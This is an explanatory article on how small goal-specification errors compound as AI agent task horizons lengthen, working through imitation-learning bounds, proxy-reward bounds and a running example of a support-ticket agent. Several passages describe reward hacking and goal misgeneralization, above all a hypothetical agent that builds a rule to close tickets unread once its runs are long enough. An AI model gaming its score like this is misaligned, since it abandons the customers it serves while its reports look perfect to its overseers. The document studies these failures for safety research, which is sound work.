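# How small errors in goal specification compound as agent task horizons lengthen

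## What it means for a goal error to compound

An AI agent is a system, today usually built around a language model, that acts over many steps. It runs code, sends messages or moves through a game, observes the result and chooses what to do next. People give agents goals through written instructions or through a numerical score during training, but these seldom match exactly what they have in mind. A small mismatch may do little harm over a single step. Whether that remains true over hundreds or thousands of steps is an open question in AI safety, and many worry that it does not. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, says that over a long run, even a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Researchers often call this compounding. The word comes from interest on a debt, which grows faster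 than in proportion to time, so using it assumes that the harm from a goal error grows that way too, which the evidence may or may not support.

### Wrong goals and wrong steps

Suppose a company asks an agent to clear a backlog of customer support tickets and scores it by the number of tickets it closes. This is a realistic case, since *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the triage of customer service requests among the more autonomous uses of Anthropic's models. The company chose this score because closing a ticket usually means solving the customer's problem, but the agent can also close a ticket without solving the problem. This difference between the goal the company gave and the goal it intended is a specification error.

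Now suppose the company had scored the agent on problems solved, and the agent tells a customer to reset the wrong device. This is an execution error, because the agent took a wrong step toward the right goal. Or suppose the company added a rule, "never close a ticket unread", which the agent follows in the morning and ignores by the afternoon. Perhaps the rule was lost during context compaction, when software summarises an agent's earlier history so that the run can continue within the model's limited input. This is goal drift, movement away from the original goal during a run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) stress in *Technical Report* that even a well-specified goal can drift. They count omissions as well as acts, so leaving a wrongly closed ticket shut would qualify. Newer models drift less, but *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that they often adopt a weaker agent's drift when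 they take over its history.

These cases are easier to tell apart by when the error arises than by how severe it is. The specification error is already at its full size before the agent handles its first ticket. Drift starts at zero, and a wrong reply can occur at any point in the task.

A correct specification doesn't guarantee a correct goal, however. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earned a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. For long runs, this failure belongs with specification errors because the agent works competently towards the wrong end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) gives a test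 for it: the agent has the abilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal. By this test, a support agent that closes a ticket without solving it, though it could have, has misgeneralized its goal, while one that tries to solve the ticket and fails has not.

The distinction matters because the remedy for wrong steps can make the effects of a wrong goal worse. An agent that predicts the results of its actions better will make fewer blunders. But if its goal is wrong, it will also pursue that goal more competently, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out. Langosco and colleagues add that an incompetent agent risks only accidents, while a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

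In real cases, goal errors can be hard to separate from capability failures. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that a wrong goal often brings a capability failure with it, so an observer cannot easily tell which came first. Misread instructions are also hard to classify, because the agent was given the right goal but pursues a slightly wrong one after the misreading. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that understand the general task but miss an exception or a prohibition in the prompt, then carry the omission through many later operations.

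One attempt to measure the difference borrows a tool from statistics. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt the same task repeatedly, usually at least 30 times, and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that recurs in every attempt, such as when an agent closes the same ticket unsolved every time. Variance is the scatter between attempts, such as when the agent sends a different wrong reply each time. In the researchers' experiments, variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This finding is mostly about wrong steps, since the researchers believe that their tasks contained no meaningful misspecification. They also worry that, where misspecification exists, it would come to dominate the error as models grow more capable. Bias is also defined relative to a target,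 so an agent that closes every ticket, solved or not, has no error when measured against "tickets closed".

Studies of failure show the same tilt towards execution. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to trace each of 95 failed runs to the earliest fault behind it. Only 13 of these faults arose in the phase that sets the goal, constraints and permissions; most were wrong decisions or fabrications later in the run. But nearly all the runs were attempts at benchmark questions with known answers, which leave little room for a wrong goal.

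### Rewards, policies and regret

The theory uses terms from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error on a numerical score. At each step the agent is in a state (what is in the queue, what the customer has written) and takes an action (reply, close, escalate). A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The true reward R scores what people want. The proxy reward is the imperfect score people use to train or instruct the agent. Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward in a way the designers would reject.

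Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the value of a policy π under a reward R as

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over chance. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so an agent with γ = 0.99 effectively looks about 100 steps ahead, and one with γ = 0.999 about 1,000.

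The factor (1 − γ) at the front turns the discounted total into a weighted average per step. If an agent loses the same amount of true reward at every step, J falls by that amount whether the agent looks 100 steps ahead or 1,000, although the discounted total loss is ten times larger in the longer case. A result that harm "doesn't grow" with the horizon may therefore mean only that the average harm per step doesn't grow.

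Regret is the true reward lost by following one policy instead of a better reference policy, so it depends on which reference is chosen. Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy as reward hacking only if optimising a reasonable proxy leaves it with less true reward than a base policy, such as the behaviour of the existing human staff. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same threshold. A support agent might have large regret compared with the best possible service but not count as reward hacking, because it still serves customers better than the staff did.

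### What "small" means

A goal error can be small everywhere, meaning that the proxy and the true reward differ by at most some amount c at every state and action, or it can be small on average over the situations that ordinarily arise. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually ensure only that the error is small on average, because they picture typical behaviour and choose a score that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for instance, higher average vehicle speed goes with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally. The researchers found that in many realistic cases the proxy and the true reward differed by arbitrarily large amounts in states that normal behaviour seldom or never reaches.

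This is the difficulty with the ticket agent. Human staff rarely close tickets they haven't solved, so in their records closing looks like an excellent measure of solving. They almost never close the entire queue unread, so that case barely affects the average error, however much harm it would do. But an agent that maximises closures has every reason to do this. Once the agent behaves differently from the staff, a bound on the average error no longer limits the harm any one step can do, whereas a bound that holds everywhere still does.

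The harm from a goal error also depends on more than its size. Even a large omission can be harmless if it never reverses a choice. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, imagine a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. If its score leaves out the kitchen and counts only the attic and bedroom, no choice that scores higher is ever truly worse. If the score counts only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning both other rooms, even though cleaning both is worth more. They call a proxy, such as this score, hackable if some policy does better than another by the proxy but worse by the true reward.

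### Four horizons

"Long-horizon" can refer to several quantities, and claims about compounding often slide between them.

| Term | What it counts | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizon, T | Sequential steps that the task takes | Every reading, reply and closure it takes to empty the queue |
| Optimisation horizon | Future steps that count when training or planning chooses the current action | Whether next week's complaint weighs against today's closure |
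| Time horizon | Length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a fixed success rate | Human working time on the kind of ticket that the agent solves half the time |
| Unsupervised run | Steps between one human check and the next | Tickets the agent handles before a manager looks |

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) treats the task horizon as a property of the task, regardless of which system attempts it. The number of steps an agent takes also depends on its errors. Wang and colleagues observe that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into one of eighty, so a graph of failures against observed length may partly reflect errors lengthening runs. Steps also differ enormously in consequence. In one simulated office run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague where some code was located. It renamed its own account after the colleague, messaged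 the wrong person and waited. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent.

Designers choose the optimisation horizon, through γ or through the software around the model. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) treats the number of steps an agent plans before it acts as a separate design variable. An agent can work on a task for a year while optimising only for the next closure, which is a horizon of one step.

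The time horizon has a misleading name, because it measures an agent's capability and not how long the agent can act on its own. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed on human experts, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. These horizons have grown quickly. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a support backlog is a short task even if T runs into the tens of thousands. METR also designs its tasks to be well specified, with clear criteria for success, so a longer time horizon is no evidence about what an agent does with a flawed goal.

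How long an agent runs unsupervised depends on people. Anthropic's study, citing METR, put the time horizon of its model Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while even the 99.9th percentile of uninterrupted work in its coding tool was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the figures directly, since the first measures how long a task takes a human and the second how long the agent ran. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that run indefinitely across many sessions, so a run need not end when a task does. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) lists the interval between human checks as a separate quantity and warns that a longer horizon compounds whatever goes unchecked. A manager who approves the closure of each ticket can limit the unsupervised run to a single ticket, however long the backlog.

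A company can lengthen an agent's horizon in two ways. It can run the same policy for longer, which gives the policy's existing faults more chances to do damage. Or it can train the agent to look further ahead, which may produce a different policy that exploits the score in ways a short-sighted agent would never find worthwhile.

### How harm could grow

Let hₜ be the true reward lost at step t, compared with a good reference policy. Total harm after T steps is then

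H(T) = h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T

and the dispute is about how hₜ behaves.

If hₜ stays constant, total harm grows in proportion to T, so it does not compound the way interest does. If the support agent closes the same share of tickets each day without solving them, it does twice as much harm over twice as many days.

Total harm grows faster than the number of steps, T, if the harm per step, hₜ, rises during the task. For example, customers with unsolved problems might write again, angrier and with more complicated cases, and the agent closes those too. If hₜ rises steadily from zero, total harm grows roughly with the square of T, so ten times as many steps cause about a hundred times the harm.

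An error can also cause no harm until a run reaches a threshold length. Suppose the agent could set up a filter that closes every new ticket on arrival, but only by obtaining a permission, writing the filter and switching it on. This is a multi-step strategy, meaning that it needs several actions that work only together. A run too short to fit them all in shows no harm from it, so tests on short runs would give no warning. Evidence of sudden change needs careful reading, because the horizontal axis is often something other than T. For example, Skalse and colleagues describe cases in which the true reward climbs and then collapses as the amount of optimisation during training increases.

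Finally, harm may level off if something corrects the errors and hₜ falls fast enough towards zero. Much depends on recoverability, which is how easily a competent agent can get back on course after one wrong action. An agent can often recover from a wrong reply, because the customer writes back and the agent tries again. Trying again does little to correct a specification error. An agent that judges its work by closures finds nothing wrong and has no reason to look back, so the correction has to come from a manager, a customer or an audit. Experiments in which agents recover from their own mistakes are therefore weak evidence that harm from a wrong goal will level off.

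### Success rates and harm

Most measurements of long runs report how often the agent succeeds, and a success rate can fall sharply while harm grows slowly. Suppose an agent errs independently on 1% of steps, and any error makes the task fail. It completes 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. If it carried on after each error, the expected number of wrong steps would grow in proportion to the length of the run, from 0.1 to 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues call independent errors only a "useful null model", because real runs deviate from it. But even where the model holds, the exponential curve gives the chance of finishing without an error and doesn't measure how much damage errors do.

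Failure can also be harmless, and an agent that stops to ask for help may have prevented the worst outcome. The reverse case matters more for goal errors. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent can complete its task while taking unnecessary risks that standard success metrics do not penalise. The ticket agent with an empty queue likewise has a perfect success rate on the measure its employer chose. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) criticises pass-or-fail scoring because a single bit hides violations along the way.

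### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theorems about imitation and reward can establish exactly how fast harm grows under stated assumptions, but not whether a particular agent satisfies them. Arguments about catastrophe identify mechanisms, especially ones that might appear only past a threshold, but supply no rates. Reinforcement learning experiments come closest to a direct test because the experimenter writes both the true and the proxy reward and can measure the gap, though the environments are far simpler than an office. Experiments on language model agents use more realistic tasks, but many of them measure execution errors or drift. Reports from deployment concern real stakes, but nobody observes the true reward, and the records are often fragmented. In Anthropic's data from customers' own agents, for instance, the analysts could examine only individual actions and could not reconstruct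 the runs they belonged to.

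## Theory: how copying errors grow with the number of steps

Much of the mathematics of compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task by copying an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, uses recordings of an expert at work to train a model to predict the action the expert took in each situation. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars and robots, and training a language model to predict the next word of human text works in much the same way.

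In imitation learning, the goal is to do what the expert does, so the goal is correct by definition and any error is an execution error. The theorems therefore describe execution errors, and applying them to a misspecified goal requires a further argument.

### How a copy gets lost

Unlike mislabeling a photograph, steering a car slightly wrong changes what the program sees next, and the car may end up somewhere the expert it is copying never went. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a simple controller on a human player's laps in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space. The controller kept falling off, and training it on more of the human's laps didn't help. The laps were nearly all alike, so the controller learned little from them about recovering from a mistake.

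The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The copy often got stuck against an obstacle because its training data had no examples of what to do from that position. Researchers use the term covariate shift for this difference between the situations the copy meets and the ones it trained on.

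### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a number on the damage. Write π* for the expert's policy, π for the copy's and T for the number of steps. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J(π) is the expected total cost of a run, so here a lower J is better. Let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert visits. Then

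J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

To see why, suppose the copy errs with probability ε at each step while it is still on the expert's path. By step t it has left the path with probability at most about tε. Because ε measures errors only in the expert's situations, it doesn't limit what the copy does after leaving the path, and in the worst case the copy incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost at step t is therefore about tε, and the sum over the whole run is about T²ε/2. The bound is twice as large because it must also hold for copies whose errors fall mostly at the start, when the most steps remain.

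Some tasks really do behave this badly. Ross and colleagues quote an example that Kääriäinen devised in 2006, in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

The formula fits a task with two possible outputs in which each prediction builds on the previous one. During training, the learner sees the correct previous output and errs with probability ε. In use, it sees its own previous output, so a single mistake makes everything after it wrong until a second mistake flips the sequence back. The numbers below assume one error per thousand predictions (ε = 0.001).

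| Steps, T | Mistakes if errors did not spread, Tε | Expected mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | Bound, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4,750 | 100,000 |

Going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the mistakes by about 87, close to the factor of 100 that quadratic growth would give. Going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies them by 60, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 by only 17. By then the learner is wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing, so mistakes grow linearly with the number of steps.

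This flattening is general because each step adds at most 1 to the total, so the total can never exceed T. At 10,000 steps, the bound in the table is ten times the worst possible total. Growth is quadratic while a copy goes from nearly always on course to nearly always lost. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this period ends after a few thousand steps, after which the harm is large but grows only linearly with the number of steps.

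### Training on the learner's own mistakes

In 2011 Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the researchers record every situation it reaches, including ones the expert would never have got into. In early rounds the expert may take some of the turns, so that the run doesn't collapse at once.
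3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action it would have taken there.
4. The researchers add the labelled situations to the data and retrain the learner on everything collected so far.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the version that performs best on validation.

In theory, the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to T. In the experiments, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never after 15. Mario learned to get unstuck because the later rounds contained many examples of being stuck. The gain was smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that test, the only part of the learner's input that depended on its earlier choices was its guess at the previous letter, so there was less compounding error to correct.

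For a policy trained this way, the bound becomes

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is a numerical measure of recoverability. If an expert driver can bring a swerving car back into its lane within a few seconds, u is a small constant and harm grows in proportion to T. If one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T itself, and the quadratic bound returns.

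The ε in T²ε is the learner's error rate in situations the expert encounters, whereas the ε in uTε is its error rate in situations the learner itself encounters, which are more varied and often harder. A simple model may copy the expert well on a clear road and poorly at the road's edge. Its ε can therefore be larger under DAgger than under behaviour cloning, even though each error has milder consequences.

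### What no method can avoid in the worst case

The quadratic bound takes ε as given, regardless of how much data the learner has had. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that this makes the original worst case less serious than it looks, because behaviour cloning copies the expert perfectly after one demonstration on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth.

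They then asked how much any learner must lose after N demonstrations of a task with |S| possible states. Their answer was that for every learner there is some task on which the expected loss is at least of the order of

|S|T²/N

This holds even if the learner can query the expert during its own runs, as DAgger does. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic (always takes the same action in the same situation), so DAgger cannot improve on it in the worst case.

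The difficult tasks are those where the learner cannot recover from a mistake. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) show why in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*. With |S| states and N expert demonstrations, the learner has a chance of about |S|/N at each step of being in a state where it has never seen the expert act. It has to guess, and a wrong guess loses the reward from every later step. The expected loss at step t is therefore about |S|t/N, and the total over T steps grows with T². A learner that knows how the environment responds to its actions can plan a route back, which reduces the growth to T^1.5. They also proved that, with three or more states, no method can improve on that exponent. On tasks where recovery is easy, querying the expert reduces the growth to linear.

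### When length stops mattering

Rajaraman and colleagues allowed the expert to follow a different rule at every step, so that learning what to do at step 5 gives no help at step 500. Neural networks don't work like that, because they apply the same parameters at every step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this makes a great difference. They studied behaviour cloning with log loss, the standard training objective for language models, which penalises the copy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward lost relative to the expert is at most

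8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the most reward a whole run can earn, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses between. T does not appear.

The result depends on three assumptions. The first concerns how rewards are counted. If a run earns a single point for success at the end, R is 1 and the loss doesn't grow with length. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the loss grows linearly. The second is realisability, which means the learner can represent the expert's policy. The third is parameter sharing across steps. Without it, log|Π| grows with T, and the loss again grows quadratically when every step can earn a point. If the expert acts partly at random and every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed can also grow with T², unless individual deviations make little difference.

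This is consistent with the earlier bound, which combines two worst cases that cannot happen together. The average error per step is largest when the copy goes wrong throughout a few runs, but a given average does the most damage when each error falls in a different run and ruins it. Foster and colleagues bound the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in a run. This chance is the same whether the expert or the copy is in control, because both pass through the same situations until they first disagree. A run with no disagreement loses nothing, and the chance of a disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/n however long the runs are.

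The researchers tested this by training networks to copy expert networks, scaling the reward so that the expert's average total stayed fixed as runs got longer. In Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure learns to walk, the loss hardly changed as runs went from 50 steps to 500. In the Atari game Beamrider, it fell slightly, probably because longer demonstrations contain more examples. The loss rose with length when a small transformer learned to complete strings of brackets so that each one closed in the right order. The researchers attribute this rise to longer strings needing a more complicated policy, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity rose too. A simple driving game showed the same effect more mildly.

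In all these tests, the copy had the same architecture as its expert, so it could in principle match the expert exactly. The experiments therefore support the theorem where its assumptions hold, but they are much weaker evidence about a model copying something beyond its capacity.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

A learner can match a button press exactly, but matching a steering angle exactly is practically impossible. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can estimate a smooth function from n exact samples to within about 1/n and still have no chance of matching its value exactly. The proofs by Ross and Bagnell and by Foster and colleagues rely on exact matches, or on something equivalent, so they don't cover actions like steering angles.

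Here errors can grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed tasks in which the error of any smooth, simple copy of the expert, when used for T steps, exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor of the order of 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 1.6 after 10 steps and about 130 after 100. This is surprising because the systems are stable. The effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both when nobody touches the controls and when the expert is in charge.

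The construction uses two systems that need different corrections in one particular direction. The demonstrations look identical in both, so the learner cannot tell which system it faces. Once it copies the expert's behaviour in the directions it has seen, any correction it applies in the remaining direction makes at least one of the systems unstable and amplifies the error there. In simulation, the copy performed worse in use as training went on, even while its error on unseen demonstrations fell, so choosing between copies by their accuracy on the expert's data would have selected the wrong ones. Random noise did better than every learned policy because it let the system settle.

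There are several ways to avoid exponential error growth. If the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations, plain behaviour cloning has an error bound that grows only linearly in T. A learner that knows how the system responds can restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. More complicated policies can also help, but the evidence for them comes only from this one construction. For example, action chunking, in which the robot commits to several actions before looking again, avoided exponential growth in the simulations. If the system is unstable without the expert, no method that learns from recordings alone can prevent growth of the order of 2^T in the worst case.

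Language models choose from a finite list of tokens (words or fragments of words), so the exponential result doesn't apply to them directly. It matters more for robots, and it shows that a system that is stable under an expert's control may not be stable under a near-perfect copy of that expert.

### Extensions to language models

For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues therefore applies to next-token prediction, provided that the model can represent what it is learning to imitate. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when it can't, for example when a small model learns from a much larger one. Statisticians call this misspecification, which is a confusing name here because the target is correct and the model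 only lacks the capacity to match it.

In that case, errors grow with the length T again. Distance here means a standard statistical distance between the whole sequences of text that a model and its target produce. If the best available model has a squared distance of ε² from the target, next-token prediction may select a model whose squared distance is about Tε², up to a fixed maximum. The loss in quality can be as large as the distance itself, so it could grow with the square root of T.

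Changing the training objective helps only to a limited extent. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any objective that sums a per-token loss has this problem in the worst case, including those used in DAgger-style methods. The data contain enough information to avoid the problem, but the method that extracts this information requires too much computation to be practical. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can do substantially better, even for a simplified class of language models.

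Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied DAgger to software agents in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. They trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix bugs in real code, using a 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher. Student and teacher alternated at random within each run, with the teacher acting less often as training progressed. The teacher supplied its preferred action at every turn, including those where the student acted. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the students solved 27.3% and 29.8%, which was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best alternative.

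Those points must come from something other than reducing covariate shift, because the best alternative also trained the student on its own runs. A likely source is the teacher's interventions, which bring a weak student to useful parts of a task that it would seldom reach alone. The experiment also reports success rates and does not measure how the loss changes with T.

*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) raises two further doubts about using DAgger for such agents. DAgger requires the teacher to judge every action immediately, although many actions turn out right or wrong only later, when a tool returns a result or the task fails. It also treats the teacher's labels as correct, but a language model acting as teacher makes mistakes.

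### From imperfect copies to wrong goals

The feedback behind these results also operates when the goal is wrong, because an agent's actions still determine which situations it meets. The ε in Ross and Bagnell's bound is an average over familiar behaviour, much like the small average error of a proxy reward. But an agent that copies enters unfamiliar situations by accident, at a rate that ε limits, whereas an agent that maximises a proxy reward may seek them out because they score higher. Separate theorems about wrong rewards address how much true reward can be lost this way.

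Recoverability carries over only in part to an agent with the wrong goal. How easily an error can be undone depends partly on the world, whatever caused the error. For example, a company can reopen a closed ticket but may be unable to restore a deleted account. However, the definition of u assumes that the expert takes over after the mistake. A copy trained with DAgger acts roughly as if this had happened, because it has learned what the expert would do next. An agent with the wrong goal has no such tendency, so for that agent u measures the damage that would remain if a manager stepped in immediately, and each step without a manager can add more.

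The growth rates apply less well to specification errors. Quadratic growth arises because a copy starts on course and becomes more likely to have strayed as time passes. A specification error is present from the first step, so imitation theory gives no reason to expect its harm to accelerate.

With enough demonstrations, a capable learner performs almost as well as the expert it copies, but copying the expert more closely does not correct a flaw in the expert's goal. DAgger would not correct the flaw either if the person labeling new situations shared it. For example, if that person approved of closing tickets unread, they would label every new situation accordingly, and the learner would close tickets unread more consistently.

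In the bound J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε, J(π*) is the expert's own cost, and T²ε limits how much the copy adds to it. The inequality holds for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, including one that the expert was never trying to reduce. If the expert has the wrong goal, the resulting harm is all in J(π*), and the theorem doesn't limit how that term grows, except that it can't exceed T because each step costs at most 1.

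## Theory: what happens when a slightly wrong reward is pursued for longer

An agent that competently maximises a slightly wrong score may lose very little true reward or nearly all of it, depending mostly on where the score is wrong. If the score is nearly right in every situation the agent could reach, the loss grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. But if it is nearly right only in the situations people ordinarily see, the loss can stay at zero until runs reach some length and then jump.

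### When the score is nearly right everywhere

Let R be the true reward and R̃ the proxy reward, and suppose they differ by at most ε at every state and action. Let J(π) and J̃(π) be the total true and proxy rewards that a policy π earns over T steps. Each step adds an error of at most ε, so the two totals differ by at most Tε for any policy.

Let π* be the policy with the highest true total, and π̃ the policy with the highest proxy total, which is the one the agent follows. The true reward it loses is

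J(π*) − J(π̃) = [J(π*) − J̃(π*)] + [J̃(π*) − J̃(π̃)] + [J̃(π̃) − J(π̃)]

The proxy can undervalue π* by at most Tε and overvalue π̃ by at most Tε, which limits the two outer brackets. The middle bracket is never positive, because no policy has a higher proxy total than π̃. Therefore

J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ 2Tε

If each step can earn up to 1 point and the specified reward is never off by more than ε = 0.01 per step, the agent loses at most 20 points in 1,000 steps and at most 200 in 10,000. This limit grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it stays at 2% of the maximum score.

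With discounting, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) replaces T, and the limit becomes 2ε/(1 − γ). *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) proves this as part of a theorem about rewards inferred from demonstrations.

An agent can lose this much. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two actions, one worth 2ε and the other worth nothing. The agent estimates that both are worth ε, so each estimate is off by ε. Because the estimates are tied, the agent may pick the worthless action and lose 2ε. If it faces the same choice T times and picks the worthless action every time, it loses 2Tε.

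Errors in an agent's beliefs about the world can grow faster than errors in its reward. Zhu and colleagues show that if an agent's predictions of the next state are off by a probability of at most p at every step, it can misjudge a policy's total reward by up to about pT²/2 times the largest reward per step. In their example, the model wrongly includes a small chance, at every step, of entering a state that gives no further reward. As with copying errors, each mistake affects everything that follows, whereas a wrong reward at step 5 affects only that step's score. With γ = 0.99, the worst case multiplies a reward error by 100 and a prediction error by 9,900. So an agent with the right goal and slightly wrong beliefs can, in the worst case, do worse over a long run than one with accurate beliefs and a goal that is slightly wrong everywhere.

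### When the score is right only on familiar ground

The misjudgement of a policy is the sum of the errors it meets along its own path:

J̃(π) − J(π) = the expected sum, over the T steps, of R̃(sₜ, aₜ) − R(sₜ, aₜ)

An error in a situation that a policy never reaches doesn't affect that policy's score, so comparing the two scores on the staff's work shows only how well the proxy judges the staff's policy. But the proof above requires a limit on the error for whichever policy the agent chooses.

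Suppose the agent that clears support tickets earns 0.1 per step on both the proxy and the true reward when it works honestly. It can instead spend 20 steps building a rule that closes tickets unread, earning nothing on either score during those steps. Once the rule is running, every step earns 1 on the proxy and −1 on the true reward.

Over T steps, honest work earns a proxy total of 0.1T and the rule earns T − 20. Mixing the two never helps, because any honest work before the rule is running only delays the larger payments. The agent therefore builds the rule at once or not at all, and it builds it when

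T − 20 > 0.1T

which first happens at T = 23.

| Steps, T | Proxy total from honest work | Proxy total from the rule | What the agent does | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | Honest work | 0 |
| 22 | 2.2 | 2 | Honest work | 0 |
| 23 | 2.3 | 3 | Builds the rule | 5.3 |
| 50 | 5 | 30 | Builds the rule | 35 |
| 100 | 10 | 80 | Builds the rule | 90 |
| 200 | 20 | 180 | Builds the rule | 200 |

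The agent would behave perfectly in tests of up to 22 steps, and the two scores would match exactly because they agree at every step of honest work. They also agree during the 20 steps of set-up, so someone comparing them as the agent works would find no discrepancy until step 21.

From T = 23 onwards the loss is 1.1T − 20. Each step with the rule running adds the same 1.1 points to the loss, yet between 23 steps and 200 the run becomes about nine times longer and the loss about 38 times larger. By 200 steps the loss is growing almost in proportion to the length of the run. A few measurements just above a threshold can therefore make harm appear to accelerate when the harm per step is constant.

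The proxy gives 1 where the true reward is −1, so the largest difference between the scores, ε, is 2. The 2Tε limit is therefore 4T, or 400 points for a run of 100 steps. The agent loses only 90 points, so the limit holds, but it is useless because it exceeds the most the agent could lose.

### What moves the threshold

An agent that needs only 5 steps to build the rule switches at T = 6. On a run of 22 steps it loses 19.2 points, while the slower agent loses nothing. Greater skill at building the rule can therefore make previously safe run lengths unsafe, even if the score stays the same. Greater skill at honest work delays the switch. If honest steps earned 0.5 on both scores, an agent that needs 20 steps of set-up would not switch until T = 41.

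So far T has been both the length of the run and how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose a run lasts 10,000 steps but the agent considers only the next 22 at each step. It never builds the rule, because honest work always scores higher over 22 steps. If it considers 23, it starts building immediately and loses 10,980 points by the end. In this example, a longer run is harmful only if the agent looks far enough ahead to find the rule worthwhile.

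A discount factor is a less reliable safeguard than a fixed planning limit. With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps, half the time the rule takes to build, but the agent still builds it. This is because steps after the twentieth carry about 12% of the total weight, and each yields ten times the reward of honest work. The agent switches from honest work to building the rule once γ exceeds about 0.89.

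*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains such sudden switches geometrically. It represents each policy as a point, with coordinates that record how often the policy takes each action in each state, with discounting. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners, and a reward function defines a direction in this space. The best policy is at the corner furthest in that direction. Turning the direction slightly usually leaves the same corner furthest out, so a small change in the reward usually leaves the best policy unchanged. Past a critical angle, a different corner becomes the furthest, and the best policy "snaps" to it. For the ticket agent, the scores stay fixed and the longer run changes the shape of the solid, but the best policy still jumps from one corner to another.

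### Staying close to familiar behaviour
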